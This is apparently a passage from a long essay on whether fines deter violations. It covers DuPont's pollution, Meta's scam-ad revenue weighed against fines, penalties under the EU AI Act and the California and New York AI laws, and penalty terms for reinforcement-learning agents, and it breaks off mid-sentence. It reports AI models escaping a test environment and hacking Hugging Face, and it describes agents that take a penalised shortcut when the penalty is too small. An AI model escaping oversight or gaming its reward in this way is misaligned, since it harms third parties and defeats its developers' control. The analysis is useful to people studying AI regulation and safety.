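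Suppose a factory is required to install a $1 million filter that costs $100,000 a year to run, but puts it off for two years. If the company earns 10% a year on its money, it gains $210,000 by keeping the $1 million. It also saves two years of running costs, which come to another $210,000 with interest. The economic benefit of the delay is $420,000.

If the EPA caught every such factory, a $420,000 penalty would cancel what each one gained by delaying. But if it catches only half, the expected penalty is $210,000, and a factory that delays comes out $210,000 ahead on average. Adding $180,000 for the seriousness of the violation raises the penalty to $600,000, but a company that thinks its chance of being caught is below 70% can still expect to profit from delay.

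In general, if B is the benefit and p the probability of being caught, the added amount has to be at least

B × (1 − p) ÷ p.

If the EPA catches half of violators, the addition has to equal the benefit, here $420,000. If it catches a quarter, the addition has to be three times the benefit, or $1.26 million. An addition based only on the seriousness of the violation doesn't account for how many violators escape, so it will be large enough only by chance.

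By 2005, the money DuPont had saved by not building and running the incinerator would have grown to more than $90 million at 9.8% interest. The EPA settled with the company that year for $16.5 million. The settlement was over DuPont's failure to disclose information, not over the emissions, so the EPA wasn't trying to recover this gain. But no other government penalty in Shapira and Zingales's list came close to recovering it either.

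Even a well-calculated penalty may be more than a company can afford. In 2026, the EPA examined Chemours's finances and set its $22.5 million penalty according to its ability to pay (Water Online, 2026). This approach avoids bankrupting a company that still has to pay for clean water and pollution controls. It also lets a corporate group limit its penalties by leaving a polluting business in a firm with little money, whether or not it created the firm for that purpose.

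### Why fines reached the mills but not DuPont

The incinerator would have cost DuPont $1 million a year, 1% or less of the profits that depended on PFOA. DuPont differed from the paper mills in what the regulator could see. A mill has a permit with numerical limits and reports its discharges regularly, so a violation appears in the regulator's records within months, and a fine can follow while the managers responsible still work there.

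PFOA had no such limit for most of the time DuPont used it. The main US law on toxic chemicals, passed in 1976, presumed that chemicals already in use were safe, and the EPA could restrict them only if it had evidence of a substantial risk. Companies had to report such evidence themselves, and DuPont had a strong incentive not to. Escalating fines couldn't work either, because they depend on a first recorded violation, and the first fine in Shapira and Zingales's account came in 1997. Until DuPont was fined, other chemical companies also had no penalty to learn from.

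Shapira and Zingales therefore put more weight on getting information out sooner than on larger fines. They suggest paying employees who report pollution a share of the eventual penalty, as US law already does for people who expose fraud against the government. Many people at DuPont knew about PFOA, but the company was one of the few large employers in the area. One employee later admitted keeping quiet because the job supported a family. A reward of tens of millions of dollars might have persuaded someone to speak up in the 1980s, when delay would have done little to reduce the penalty's present value.

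## Meta's scam advertising: fines weighed against revenue

Unlike DuPont's executives, staff at Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, compared penalties with gains in writing. In November 2024 they noted that Meta's revenue from its riskiest scam advertisements almost certainly exceeded "the cost of any regulatory settlement involving scam ads".

Reuters revealed this a year later in a series based on internal documents. The series won a Pulitzer Prize and is reprinted in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. Andy Stone, a Meta spokesman, replied that the documents gave a selective and distorted view of how the company deals with fraud. The documents describe two penalties: the fines Meta expected from governments, and a surcharge Meta put on advertisers it suspected of being scammers.

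### What Meta expected to earn and to pay

In late 2024, Meta's staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam ads, ads with clear signs of fraud, a day. These brought in about $7 billion a year. A broader estimate, which included ads for illegal gambling and banned goods, came to 10.1% of the company's 2024 revenue, or about $16 billion. Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the broader estimate "rough and overly-inclusive" and said it counted many legitimate ads, but he declined to give a corrected figure.

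Meta considered fines for scam ads certain and expected them to be as high as $1 billion. In November 2024, its staff compared the fines with revenue from ads with "higher legal risk", such as those impersonating a brand or a public figure, which they put at $3.5 billion every six months. They also recorded that Meta's leaders had decided to act only when regulation was imminent. Stone denied that this was company policy.

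These figures are revenue, but a fine comes out of profit. Meta's operating profit in 2024 was about 42% of its revenue. At that margin, $7 billion a year in revenue from scam ads yields $2.9 billion in profit, which is still almost three times the largest fine Meta expected. The margin on these ads could be higher, because Meta would need most of its servers and staff even without them.

But the gain could be much smaller. When Meta rejects an ad, it can sell the space to the next bidder. If an honest advertiser would have paid 90 cents for space that a scammer bought for a dollar, Meta earns 10 cents more from the scam ad. At that rate, $7 billion of scam ads would earn Meta an extra $700 million a year, less than the top of the range of expected fines. Comparing a fine with total revenue from scams therefore overstates what Meta had to lose by removing the ads.

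The comparison also relies on a single total for expected fines. Meta would need to know how much its fines would fall as it removed more scams, and the total doesn't show that. If Meta will have to pay $1 billion whatever it does, the fine gives it no reason to remove a single ad. In the earlier example of a firm and a limit, by contrast, each extra unit of violation raised the bill.

### How far Meta was willing to go

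In October 2024, executives presented Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, with a plan to concentrate the company's efforts against scam advertising on countries where they feared regulators would act soon. They then aimed to cut the share of revenue from scams, illegal gambling and prohibited goods from 10.1% to 7.3% by the end of 2025, 6% by the end of 2026 and 5.8% in 2027. Becker's rule would predict this choice of countries for a company that cares only about money, since the expected penalty is highest where regulators are about to act.

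Stone said that, worldwide, Meta had removed more than 134 million scam ads so far in 2025 and user reports of scam ads had fallen by 58% in 18 months. But some of that fall may be due to users giving up on reporting. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96% of valid user reports about scammers' messages.

Meta also limited how much revenue it would lose to enforcement. In the first half of 2025, the team that vetted suspicious advertisers could not take actions that would cost the company more than 0.15% of its revenue, or about $135 million. Honest ads that the team blocked by mistake counted towards the limit. Even if it made no mistakes, the team could block only about $135 million of ads, less than 4% of what the ads with higher legal risk brought in over six months.

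Stone said the 0.15% figure came from a revenue projection and was not a hard limit. Meta's targets give his account some support. Cutting these ads from 10.1% to 7.3% of revenue would mean giving up ads worth 2.8% of revenue, nearly 19 times the limit. Meta could hardly have planned such a cut within the limit unless it expected other ads to replace most of the lost income, or other teams to make most of the cuts.

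Meta's handling of Chinese advertisers is stronger evidence that revenue held enforcement back. Chinese companies spent more than $18 billion in 2024 on advertising to Meta's users abroad. About 19% of that paid for scams and other banned content. A dedicated team cut the share to 9% in the second half of the year. After what an internal document called a "follow-up from Zuck", Meta asked the team to pause and later disbanded it. By mid-2025 the share had risen to about 16%. On $18.4 billion of revenue, the seven-point rise is worth about $1.3 billion a year.

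Stone said the team was always meant to be temporary and that Zuckerberg had told staff to redouble their efforts worldwide. But Meta had shown it could halve the problem within months, so a lack of tools can't fully explain the return to 16%.

A company can also lower an expected penalty by making violations harder to find. Japanese regulators used Meta's public database of ads to check for scams. Meta's staff worked out which search terms the regulators were likely to use, ran those searches repeatedly and deleted the fraudulent ads that came up. One aim was to make such ads "not findable" for "regulators, investigators and journalists". Japan did not then require the identity checks that Meta feared, and Meta adopted the method in other countries. Stone replied that the deletions also removed the ads from Meta's platforms. That is true, but Meta was deleting the ads that regulators were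 most likely to see, so a regulator's search would have made the whole platform look cleaner than it was.

### Charging suspected scammers more

Meta banned an advertiser only if its automated systems estimated at least a 95% chance that the advertiser was committing fraud. From 2024, it charged higher ad prices to likely scammers below that threshold, and called these surcharges "penalty bids".

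Advertisers compete for space in an automated auction. Before the bidding, Meta's systems estimate the probability that each advertiser is a fraud, and a likely scammer then has to pay more than others would to win. Reuters did not report the size of the surcharge, but a simplified auction shows how one can work. Suppose a scammer bids $12 for some space, while two honest advertisers bid $8 and $6, and the winner pays just enough to beat the next bid. Meta applies the penalty by counting only part of each dollar the scammer offers:

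| How Meta counts each dollar of the scammer's bid | Scammer's bid counts as | Winner | Meta receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | $12.00 | Scammer | $8.00 |
| As 80 cents | $9.60 | Scammer | $10.00 |
| As 70 cents | $8.40 | Scammer | $11.43 |
| As 60 cents | $7.20 | Honest advertiser | $7.20 |
| Not at all (outright rejection) | – | Honest advertiser | $6.00 |

A mild penalty earns Meta more and cuts the scammer's profit, but users still see the scammer's ad. A harsher penalty keeps the ad off the screen and costs Meta 80 cents. Rejecting the ad outright costs Meta $2, because the scammer's bid no longer pushes up the price the honest advertiser pays. In this auction, Meta would earn the most from a penalty just below the level that drives the scammer away.

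In *Reuters Blows Lid on Meta's Fraud Profit Scandal*, Uren (2025) similarly argued that the surcharge was as likely to encourage Meta to accept risky ads as to stop scammers from placing them. Meta sets the surcharge, decides who pays it and keeps the money, while the people who lose their savings get none of it. The owners of the Haifa daycare centres also kept the fines, but they had not chosen the amount.

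Stone said the goal was to make suspicious advertisers less competitive, and that testing after the launch showed fewer scam reports and slightly lower ad revenue overall. If so, the surcharge didn't make Meta money, because the revenue lost from scammers it drove out exceeded the extra paid by those who stayed. Stone didn't say how large either fall was. The tests also seem to have compared penalty bids with doing nothing, so they can't show how many more scams Meta would have stopped by lowering its threshold for bans.

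The surcharge probably tends to remove the least profitable frauds and keep those that take the most money from the people who see them. If it raises the price of some advertising from $8 to $10, a fraud that makes $9 from those ads starts losing money, but one that makes $30 is still profitable.

There is a reasonable case for a penalty that falls short of a ban. If Meta's estimates are accurate, banning everyone it is 80% sure about would shut out one honest business for every four scammers. Suppose that wrongly banning an honest advertiser does harm B and leaving a scammer in place does harm H. With a probability p of fraud, a ban does more good than harm when

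p × H > (1 − p) × B.

If Meta could only ban an advertiser or do nothing, its 95% threshold would make sense only if wrongly banning one honest advertiser were as bad as letting 19 scammers carry on. At an 80% threshold, the ratio would be four to one. The 19-to-one ratio is difficult to justify for ads that can cost a victim tens of thousands of dollars, though a surcharge makes the high threshold somewhat easier to defend.

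Uncertainty doesn't explain every case either. Meta found that more than half the ads from Beijing Tengze Technology, one of its 200 largest advertisers, broke its rules against deceptive practices. It charged the company more and only later cut ties. Some large accounts could collect more than 500 strikes without Meta shutting them down. For these advertisers, the penalty worked as a price for running ads that Meta's rules prohibited.

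Rob Leathern, who used to run Meta's business integrity operations, suggested that a platform could drop agencies that bring in scam advertisers if their violation rates stay above a set threshold (Lazarus, 2025, *Former Meta integrity chief says new report reveals ‘disappointing’ ad fraud epidemic*). An agency can't avoid being dropped by paying more.

### Taiwan's fine for each ad

Meta could also deal with uncertainty by making advertisers prove who they are before their ads run. Its staff estimated that checking every advertiser worldwide would cost about $2 billion and could eventually reduce revenue by up to 4.8%, or $7.9 billion a year based on 2024 revenue of $164.5 billion. The checks looked more expensive than the expected fines of $1 billion, and Meta decided to introduce them only where the law required it. Stone said that verification is "not a silver bullet" and that 70% of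 Meta's revenue now comes from advertisers it considers verified.

Taiwan made refusal much more expensive. In 2024, its regulators demanded that large platforms verify all advertisers and, according to Meta's staff, threatened a fine of $180,000 for every unverified scam ad. The staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's profit in Taiwan, so leaving the market would be cheaper than disobeying. Meta rushed to comply before the deadline.

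Meta had been earning about $342 million a year in Taiwan from ads that broke its own rules. Fines of $180,000 per ad would have cancelled that revenue after 1,900 ads, and each further fine would have added to the total. In 2025, Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, for four violations. This small sum does not show that the penalty was weak. A fuel economy fine would likewise collect nothing if every carmaker met the standard.

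Taiwan's digital ministry said that ads for investment scams fell by 96% and ads impersonating people by 94%. The ministry had also built a system to scan for scam ads and a portal where people could report them, so the drop wasn't due to the fine alone. Meta found in its own tests that verification immediately reduced scam ads by up to 29% in the places that required it.

Much of the harm moved to other countries. When an unverified advertiser couldn't reach people in Taiwan, Meta's systems showed its ads more often in the other countries the advertiser had chosen. Meta recovered much of the lost revenue this way, which made complying in Taiwan cheaper than it looked. Tighter fuel economy standards had a similar side effect in Jacobsen's simulation.

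### The European case

Meta could face a much larger fine under the European Union's Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on the duties of online platforms. On 3 December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, made a preliminary finding that Meta had broken this law. According to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), Meta had neither properly assessed the risk of scam ads on Facebook and Instagram nor taken effective measures against it. Users in the EU had seen millions of such ads billions of times. The Commission wants Meta to find out who is behind each ad, for example through advertiser verification.

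Meta "firmly" rejected the findings and said it had removed 159 million ads and 16 million accounts tied to criminal scams in the past year, according to ABC News' *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* (2026). The company can now reply to the Commission before any final decision.

A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of Meta's worldwide annual turnover. Its revenue passed $200 billion in 2025, so the ceiling is more than $12 billion. To see how likely a fine of that size would have to be to outweigh the gain, suppose that:

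- The higher-risk scam ads bring in $7 billion a year, as Meta estimated in late 2024.
- The fine covers three years, since the law has applied to Facebook and Instagram since August 2023.
- A fifth of the revenue comes from the EU. Europe as a whole provides a little under a quarter of Meta's total revenue.
- Profit is 42% of revenue, and Meta keeps none of the money if it removes the ads.

The break-even probability is the gain divided by the fine. The last column applies the same calculation to a fine of $3 billion, or 1.5% of turnover:

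| Gain over three years | Amount | If the fine is $12 billion | If the fine is $3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worldwide revenue | $21 billion | Even a certain fine is too small | Even a certain fine is too small |
| Worldwide profit | $8.8 billion | 74% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| EU revenue | $4.2 billion | 35% | Even a certain fine is too small |
| EU profit | $1.8 billion | 15% | 59% |

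The bottom row is the most relevant because Meta's response in Taiwan showed that it can comply in one place and carry on as before elsewhere. If Meta had to verify every advertiser in the EU, it would also lose some honest ones. If the EU figures are a fifth of the staff's worldwide estimates and revenue is $200 billion, complying would cost about $2.8 billion over the three years, and the break-even probability would be about 24%. Both figures would be lower if Meta recovered money by selling the space to other advertisers or showing the ads in other countries.

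A fine near the ceiling would therefore be a strong deterrent even if Meta thought it fairly unlikely. But the Commission has never come close to imposing one that large. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) lists three fines under the law by July 2026: €120 million for X, €200 million for Temu and €550 million for AliExpress. AliExpress was fined for failing to assess and reduce risks, the same kind of failure the Commission alleges against Meta. A €550 million fine (about $630 million) is roughly a third of the EU profit in the table, so Meta would still make a profit even if it were certain to pay that much, provided there were no other consequences.

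Even these fines may be overturned. X is challenging its fine, and the US government has announced that it will join the case, according to Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*.

Under the European law, paying a fine doesn't entitle a company to continue what it was doing. The Commission can order it to change its conduct, then charge it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it fails to do so. For Meta the maximum is about $27 million a day, or $10 billion a year, which is more than its worldwide revenue from the higher-risk ads. Once such an order is in force, continuing is very unlikely to be profitable.

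In October 2025, the European Commission made a preliminary finding that Meta made it too hard for users to report illegal content. Thirteen months later, Meta avoided a possible fine by accepting binding commitments. It has four months to let users reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). The commitments addressed the problem without years of litigation, but Meta paid no fine for the earlier period. A company that expects the same treatment over scam ads may therefore do well to keep the revenue until the Commission is ready to decide, and then offer to comply.

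Meta faces other cases under the same law. In April, the European Commission published *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), which dealt with children under 13. In July, it published *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026).

### Fines as a share of turnover

A ceiling tied to turnover, which some AI laws also use, grows with the company and with inflation, unlike the fixed rate of the US fuel economy penalty. But turnover measures neither what a company gained from a violation nor the harm it did. The same percentage can also be tolerable for one company and ruinous for another, depending on their profit margins. A fine of 6% of turnover is about a seventh of a year's operating profit for Meta, which has a 42% margin, but two years' profit for a supermarket chain with a 3% margin.

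How much of the business depends on the violation also matters. By Meta's broad estimate, scams and banned goods brought in 10.1% of its revenue in 2024, so even the maximum fine would be less than one year of that income. Leathern has proposed that platforms give up whatever they earn from scam ads, much as the EPA tries to recover what polluters gain. Uren supported the idea because it would remove Meta's incentive to ignore the problem.

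### Why Facebook's shares rose after a $5 billion fine

Meta had already paid a larger fine, relative to its revenue, than the European law allows. In July 2019 the company, then called Facebook, agreed to pay the US Federal Trade Commission $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken an earlier order on users' privacy. That was about 9% of its 2018 revenue and 23% of that year's profit.

News of the settlement leaked on 12 July, and Facebook's shares closed 1.8% higher that day. The rise added about $10 billion to the company's market value, twice the fine, and critics took it as proof that the penalty was too small.

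The share price is weaker evidence than that. Facebook had told investors in April that it expected to pay $3 billion to $5 billion, so they had largely allowed for the fine by July. What they learned then was mainly that the case was ending without an order to change how the company made its money. Even if the fine had been a complete surprise, its effect would have been hard to detect. Facebook was worth about $580 billion, so losing $5 billion should have lowered its shares by about 0.9%, which is well within a normal day's movement.

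The scandal behind the case had hit the shares much harder. In March 2018, newspapers reported that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. On the next trading day the shares fell by about 7% and the company lost roughly $36 billion in market value, as investors worried that Facebook would lose users and advertisers and face stricter regulation. The loss resembles the fixed cost of violation that kept GM within the fuel economy standard, except that the shares recovered within about two months.

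A share price also can't show whether managers will behave differently. The settlement required Zuckerberg to certify regularly that the company was complying with its new privacy programme, and a false statement could bring him personal penalties that the company can't pay for him. This requirement barely affects the company's value, but it gives him a personal reason to make sure the company complies. DuPont's directors faced no comparable personal risk in 1984.

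## Fines in AI laws, set against developers' revenue

The European Union, California and New York have each passed a law that lets an authority fine the companies behind the most capable AI models. For a company of Meta's size, the maximum fine is billions of dollars in the EU and $3 million or less per violation in the two states. All three laws are too new to have much of an enforcement record, but their texts show that the fine is often the smaller part of what a developer stands to lose.

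### What each law allows

The EU's AI Act has separate fines for companies that provide general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Article 101* caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission imposes them, and only on providers that broke the rules intentionally or negligently. It can also fine a provider for sending it misleading information, refusing it access to a model or ignoring a measure it has requested. These powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

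The Act's highest fines are for prohibited practices, such as using AI to manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, a law firm's guide, gives the maximum as 7% of turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher. National authorities can fine any company that sells or uses such a system. The bans have applied since February 2025 and the article on fines since that August. But according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the Commission announced that enforcement would start in August 2026.

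California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk*, 2025). It covers "frontier" models, which take an exceptional amount of computing power to train. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state. Violations carry penalties of up to $1 million each, depending on severity (Public.Law, *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*). Only the state's Attorney General can sue to collect them.

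New York's RAISE Act copies much of this but doesn't take effect until 1 January 2027. According to the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the state's attorney general will be able to seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The higher maximum for repeat violations is a mild version of the EPA's escalating fines for polluters.

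In both states, these fines apply only to developers whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must also report incidents, but neither state's penalty section covers them. Like US carmakers since July 2025, they have a rule to follow but face no fine for breaking it.

### The ceilings against revenue

The large example is Meta, which develops AI models and sells advertising, and had revenue of just over $200 billion in 2025. The small example is a hypothetical developer with revenue just above $500 million, the minimum at which either state could fine it. Euro amounts are converted at about $1.15 per euro.

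| Maximum fine | Meta | Share of revenue | Small developer | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general-purpose models | $6 billion | 3% | $17 million | 3.4% |
| AI Act, prohibited practices | $14 billion | 7% | $40 million | 8% |
| SB 53, each violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | 0.0005% | $1 million | 0.2% |
| RAISE Act, each later violation | $3 million | 0.0015% | $3 million | 0.6% |

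For Meta, with revenue of $200 billion, a 3% fine is $6 billion, while a $1 million fine is 0.0005% of revenue. For the small developer, 3% would be only $15 million, so the fixed amount of €15 million (about $17 million) applies instead. Meta takes in $1 million roughly every two and a half minutes, compared with about 17 hours for the small developer.

The total fine in California depends heavily on how a court counts violations. It would take 6,000 violations to reach the $6 billion that Europe can impose in a single fine. SB 53's penalty section doesn't specify whether a framework that stays unpublished for a year is one violation or 365. If each day counted separately, the maximum would be $365 million, which is less than 0.2% of Meta's revenue but 73% of the small developer's.

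Legislators in both states started with higher figures. California cut SB 53's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a State Assembly analysis. New York reduced its two ceilings from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The difference is trivial for Meta, since even $30 million is only 0.015% of its revenue. The original New York fines would have been 2% and 6% of the small developer's revenue, so the smallest companies the law covers benefited most from the cuts.

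The European ceiling on fines grows with turnover, like the one Meta faces over scam advertising, and is based on all of a company's revenue. Meta's maximum fine would therefore depend on its advertising revenue even if the model at fault earned almost nothing.

For small developers, the fixed €15 million limit can be more severe than the percentage. It equals 75% of a year's revenue for a start-up with a turnover of €20 million. For prohibited practices, small firms and start-ups face the lower of the two amounts, according to Sorena's *EU AI Act Enforcement*, so the same start-up's maximum would be 7%, or €1.4 million. Article 101 has no such concession. On paper, the start-up could owe more for failing to hand over documents about its model than for a practice the EU has banned. However, Article 101 requires fines to be proportionate, so the Commission would be unlikely to impose one near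 the limit.

### Powers other than fines

The European Commission can also inspect a model, tell the provider to reduce its risks, and restrict or withdraw it from the EU market. If a developer earns 20% of its total revenue from one model in the EU, losing that market for a year would cost it nearly seven times the maximum fine.

If a developer ignores an order to withdraw a model, Article 101 provides for another fine with the same 3% ceiling. If the EU accounts for 20% of the developer's revenue and its profit margin there is above 15%, a year of ignoring the order earns it more than the maximum fine (20% × 15% = 3% of total revenue). The article also mentions periodic penalty payments but, unlike the Digital Services Act, doesn't set a rate for them. The developer would still have to worry about repeated fines, and about business customers not wanting to build on a model that regulators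 have ordered it to withdraw.

Neither state law lets the state order a model off the market. New York's comes closest, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement that names its owners and contacts. This requirement resembles a licence, but the act does not explicitly let the state reject a complete statement. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus any unpaid fees. A developer that cared only about money might find that cheap, but the public could see that it had not filed, because the state will publish a list of the developers that have.

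Otherwise, the two states rely on requiring developers to make disclosures and holding them to what they disclosed. Both ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Both also treat a large developer's failure to follow its own framework as a violation, which makes the company's safety policy legally enforceable.

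A drawback is that a company can reduce its exposure to fines by promising less, and it is hard to prove that anyone broke a vague framework. *Trust but Verify* (Singer and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists how detailed the frameworks should be among the choices California faces.

California's *SB 53* exempts incident reports from public-records requests, and New York has the same exemption. California's emergency services office will publish annual findings from 2027, but only in anonymised and aggregated form, according to ZwillGen's *Artificial Intelligence*. New York's equivalent starts in 2028.

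This secrecy weakens the threat to a company's reputation, but it may also make a small fine more effective. Suppose news of an incident would cost a developer $50 million in lost business, and an unreported incident has a 10% chance of coming out. Hiding it then has an expected cost of 10% × ($50 million + the $1 million fine), or $5.1 million. If reports were public, reporting would cost the full $50 million, so the developer would do better to hide the incident. A confidential report would cost little more than the staff time to write it, so the developer has good reason to report.

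### Whether developers will absorb the fines

The New York Law Journal (2025) called the stakes in the RAISE Act "modest" and noted that the governor had pressed for lower penalties. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *AI at the Frontier* (2025) described SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million as high and likely to encourage companies to comply.

Which of them is right depends on what the developer would have to do to comply. Publishing a document or reporting an incident on time costs little, so a $1 million fine could well exceed what a developer saves by not doing it. Following a framework can be much more expensive, for example if the company must hold back a model until further tests are complete. The small developer takes in about $9.6 million a week. If a week's delay would cost it more than about a tenth of that, it saves money by releasing the model and paying the fine. For a company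 of Meta's size, the threshold is less than 0.03% of a week's revenue. The state fines are therefore large enough to get developers to publish documents and report incidents, but far too small, on their own, to get them to take expensive precautions.

In *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*, Steptoe warned that developers who violate the act could lose goodwill among AI users as well as being fined. The firm also pointed out that employees can sue a company that retaliates against them for raising concerns. These losses are part of the fixed cost of violation, which kept GM within the fuel economy standard when the fine was too small to do so.

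Developers also risk lawsuits by outsiders. The RAISE Act doesn't let private parties sue over violations, but it leaves their rights under other laws intact. Someone injured by an AI system could compare the precautions the developer published with what it did. Almost all of what DuPont paid resulted from private lawsuits, and the plaintiffs' lawyers had to fight for the company's internal documents. A published framework gives future plaintiffs' lawyers a starting point, though the more revealing incident reports will be harder to get.

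It isn't clear how much a violation would hurt a developer's reputation. Concern for its reputation did little to restrain DuPont. A missed filing deadline is unlikely to drive away many users, but a proven lie about whether a model could help someone build a weapon might drive away many, particularly businesses and governments.

Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy. If that is its main purpose, and if the law requires developers to report what matters, the fine only has to exceed what a developer gains by keeping quiet about risks. That is much less than what the developer gains by taking them.

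### Enforcement by late 2026

That condition failed in California's first major test. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that California decided the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. While the bill was before the legislature, its drafters had narrowed some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. That change proved more important than the cut in the fine, because with no duty to report, OpenAI would have faced an expected penalty of zero for staying silent even if the maximum fine had still been $10 million.

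New York's law might not have covered the hack either. Under that law, a developer's loss of control of a model is an incident only if it involves death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls also counts, but only if this materially increases catastrophic risk.

OpenAI disclosed the hack anyway, and Anthropic and Meta reported similar escapes within days. OpenAI would not have been fined for staying silent, so a fine can't explain its disclosure. Concern for its reputation might, but OpenAI may also have expected Hugging Face to make the hack public. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August the company asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. The motive for this request is also unclear, because it came with OpenAI's own narrow definition of what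 developers should have to monitor.

The European Commission has moved faster, sending its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers took effect. The requests went to more than 30 providers and covered safety and copyright, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), published on the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web. By late November, the Commission had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) had presented such incidents as the first test of the rules.

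The Commission's unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), or about one for each provider that received a request. This probably limits how many violations the unit can find without the companies' help.

As of early December 2026, the Commission doesn't appear to have fined a model provider or restricted a model, and California doesn't appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. New York can't yet seek penalties. There has been too little enforcement to show how developers respond to these fines.

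In November, California published recommendations that go beyond its current law, including baseline safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and the power to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. The state also wants to be able to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. The main proposals in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) do not include a larger fine.

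## Simulated robots and grid worlds: reinforcement-learning agents that pay the penalty

A program trained by reinforcement learning is shaped only by the reward its programmers define, whereas an AI developer weighing a fine also has to consider lawsuits, customers and its reputation. If an unwanted act earns the program more points than the programmers deduct for it, training pushes the program towards that act. These programs come closer than any person or company to the offenders in Becker's model, and researchers can rerun the same case with different penalties.

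Researchers call such a program an agent. It makes many attempts at a task, known as episodes, and training gradually shifts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, towards whatever earned more. To discourage some behaviour, programmers keep a second score, the cost, which might rise by 1 each time a robot enters a dangerous area. The simplest way to use both scores is to train the agent to maximise

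reward − λ × cost,

where λ is the penalty coefficient.

### A hazard on the short route

Suppose an agent gets 20 points for reaching a goal on a grid and loses 1 point for each step. The safe route takes 10 steps, so it earns 10 points. A shorter route takes 4 steps but crosses a hazard with a penalty of λ, so it earns 16 − λ, which is more than 10 whenever λ is below 6. If λ is 5, the agent crosses the hazard in every episode and earns 11 each time. A programmer who looked only at the total would rate this agent slightly above one that took the safe route.

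The agent has only one hazard to cross or avoid, so raising the coefficient λ from 0 to 5.9 doesn't change its behavior. It crosses the hazard and incurs the full penalty until λ passes 6, then stops crossing. The firm in the earlier worked example, by contrast, cut its excess a little with each increase in the fine.

Detection matters just as it does for people. If the software that records hazard entries misses half of them at random, the expected penalty is λ/2, so the coefficient has to exceed 12.

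### How skill turns a deterrent into a price

A coefficient of 7 deters the agent that needs 4 steps on the short route, because crossing the hazard would earn it only 9. But agents improve with training. If a more skilled agent needs only 2 steps, the short route earns 18 − 7 = 11, and the same penalty becomes a price worth paying. The coefficient needed to deter the agent rises as follows:

| Steps on the short route | If the software detects every entry | If it detects half |
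|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 7 | 14 |
| 2 | 8 | 16 |

Greater skill doesn't always weaken the penalty. If the agent halves its time on both routes, the safe one takes 5 steps and earns 15, the short one earns 18 − λ, and any coefficient above 3 makes the safe route the better choice. A fixed penalty becomes less effective only when the agent improves more on the short route than on the safe one.

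Experiments suggest that both happen. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents of different sizes on nine deliberately flawed rewards, then scored them on the intended reward. Four of the nine gave too little weight to some part of the reward, such as a penalty. Larger agents scored worse in only one of these four, a traffic simulation with too small a penalty for changing lanes. There the score dropped suddenly once the agent reached a certain size, much as behaviour in the grid flips when the agent gets fast enough. Larger agents did not score worse when the penalty was too small for acceleration, or for harm to public health in a simulated epidemic.

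The fourth case was the Atari game Riverraid, in which the agent flew a plane and was supposed to move smoothly. Larger agents did no worse there. But as training went on, the flawed score and the true score first rose together, and then the true score fell while the flawed one kept rising. A programmer who tested the penalty early in training would have concluded that it was large enough.

### A limit instead of a coefficient

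To choose the coefficient λ well, a programmer needs to know how much reward the agent gains from a violation, and usually finds out only by training it. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, 2018) lists choosing the coefficient by hand among the main approaches to training under constraints, but this can be slow. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) describes a search for the coefficient that would make a neural network use half of its connections. The search took seven complete training runs, two to find coefficients on either side of the target and five to close in on it.

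The alternative is the constrained formulation, in which the programmer states how much cost is acceptable and leaves the coefficient to the training method:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d.

A common way to solve this uses a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty coefficient that changes during training. After each round, the method compares the agent's average cost with the limit and updates

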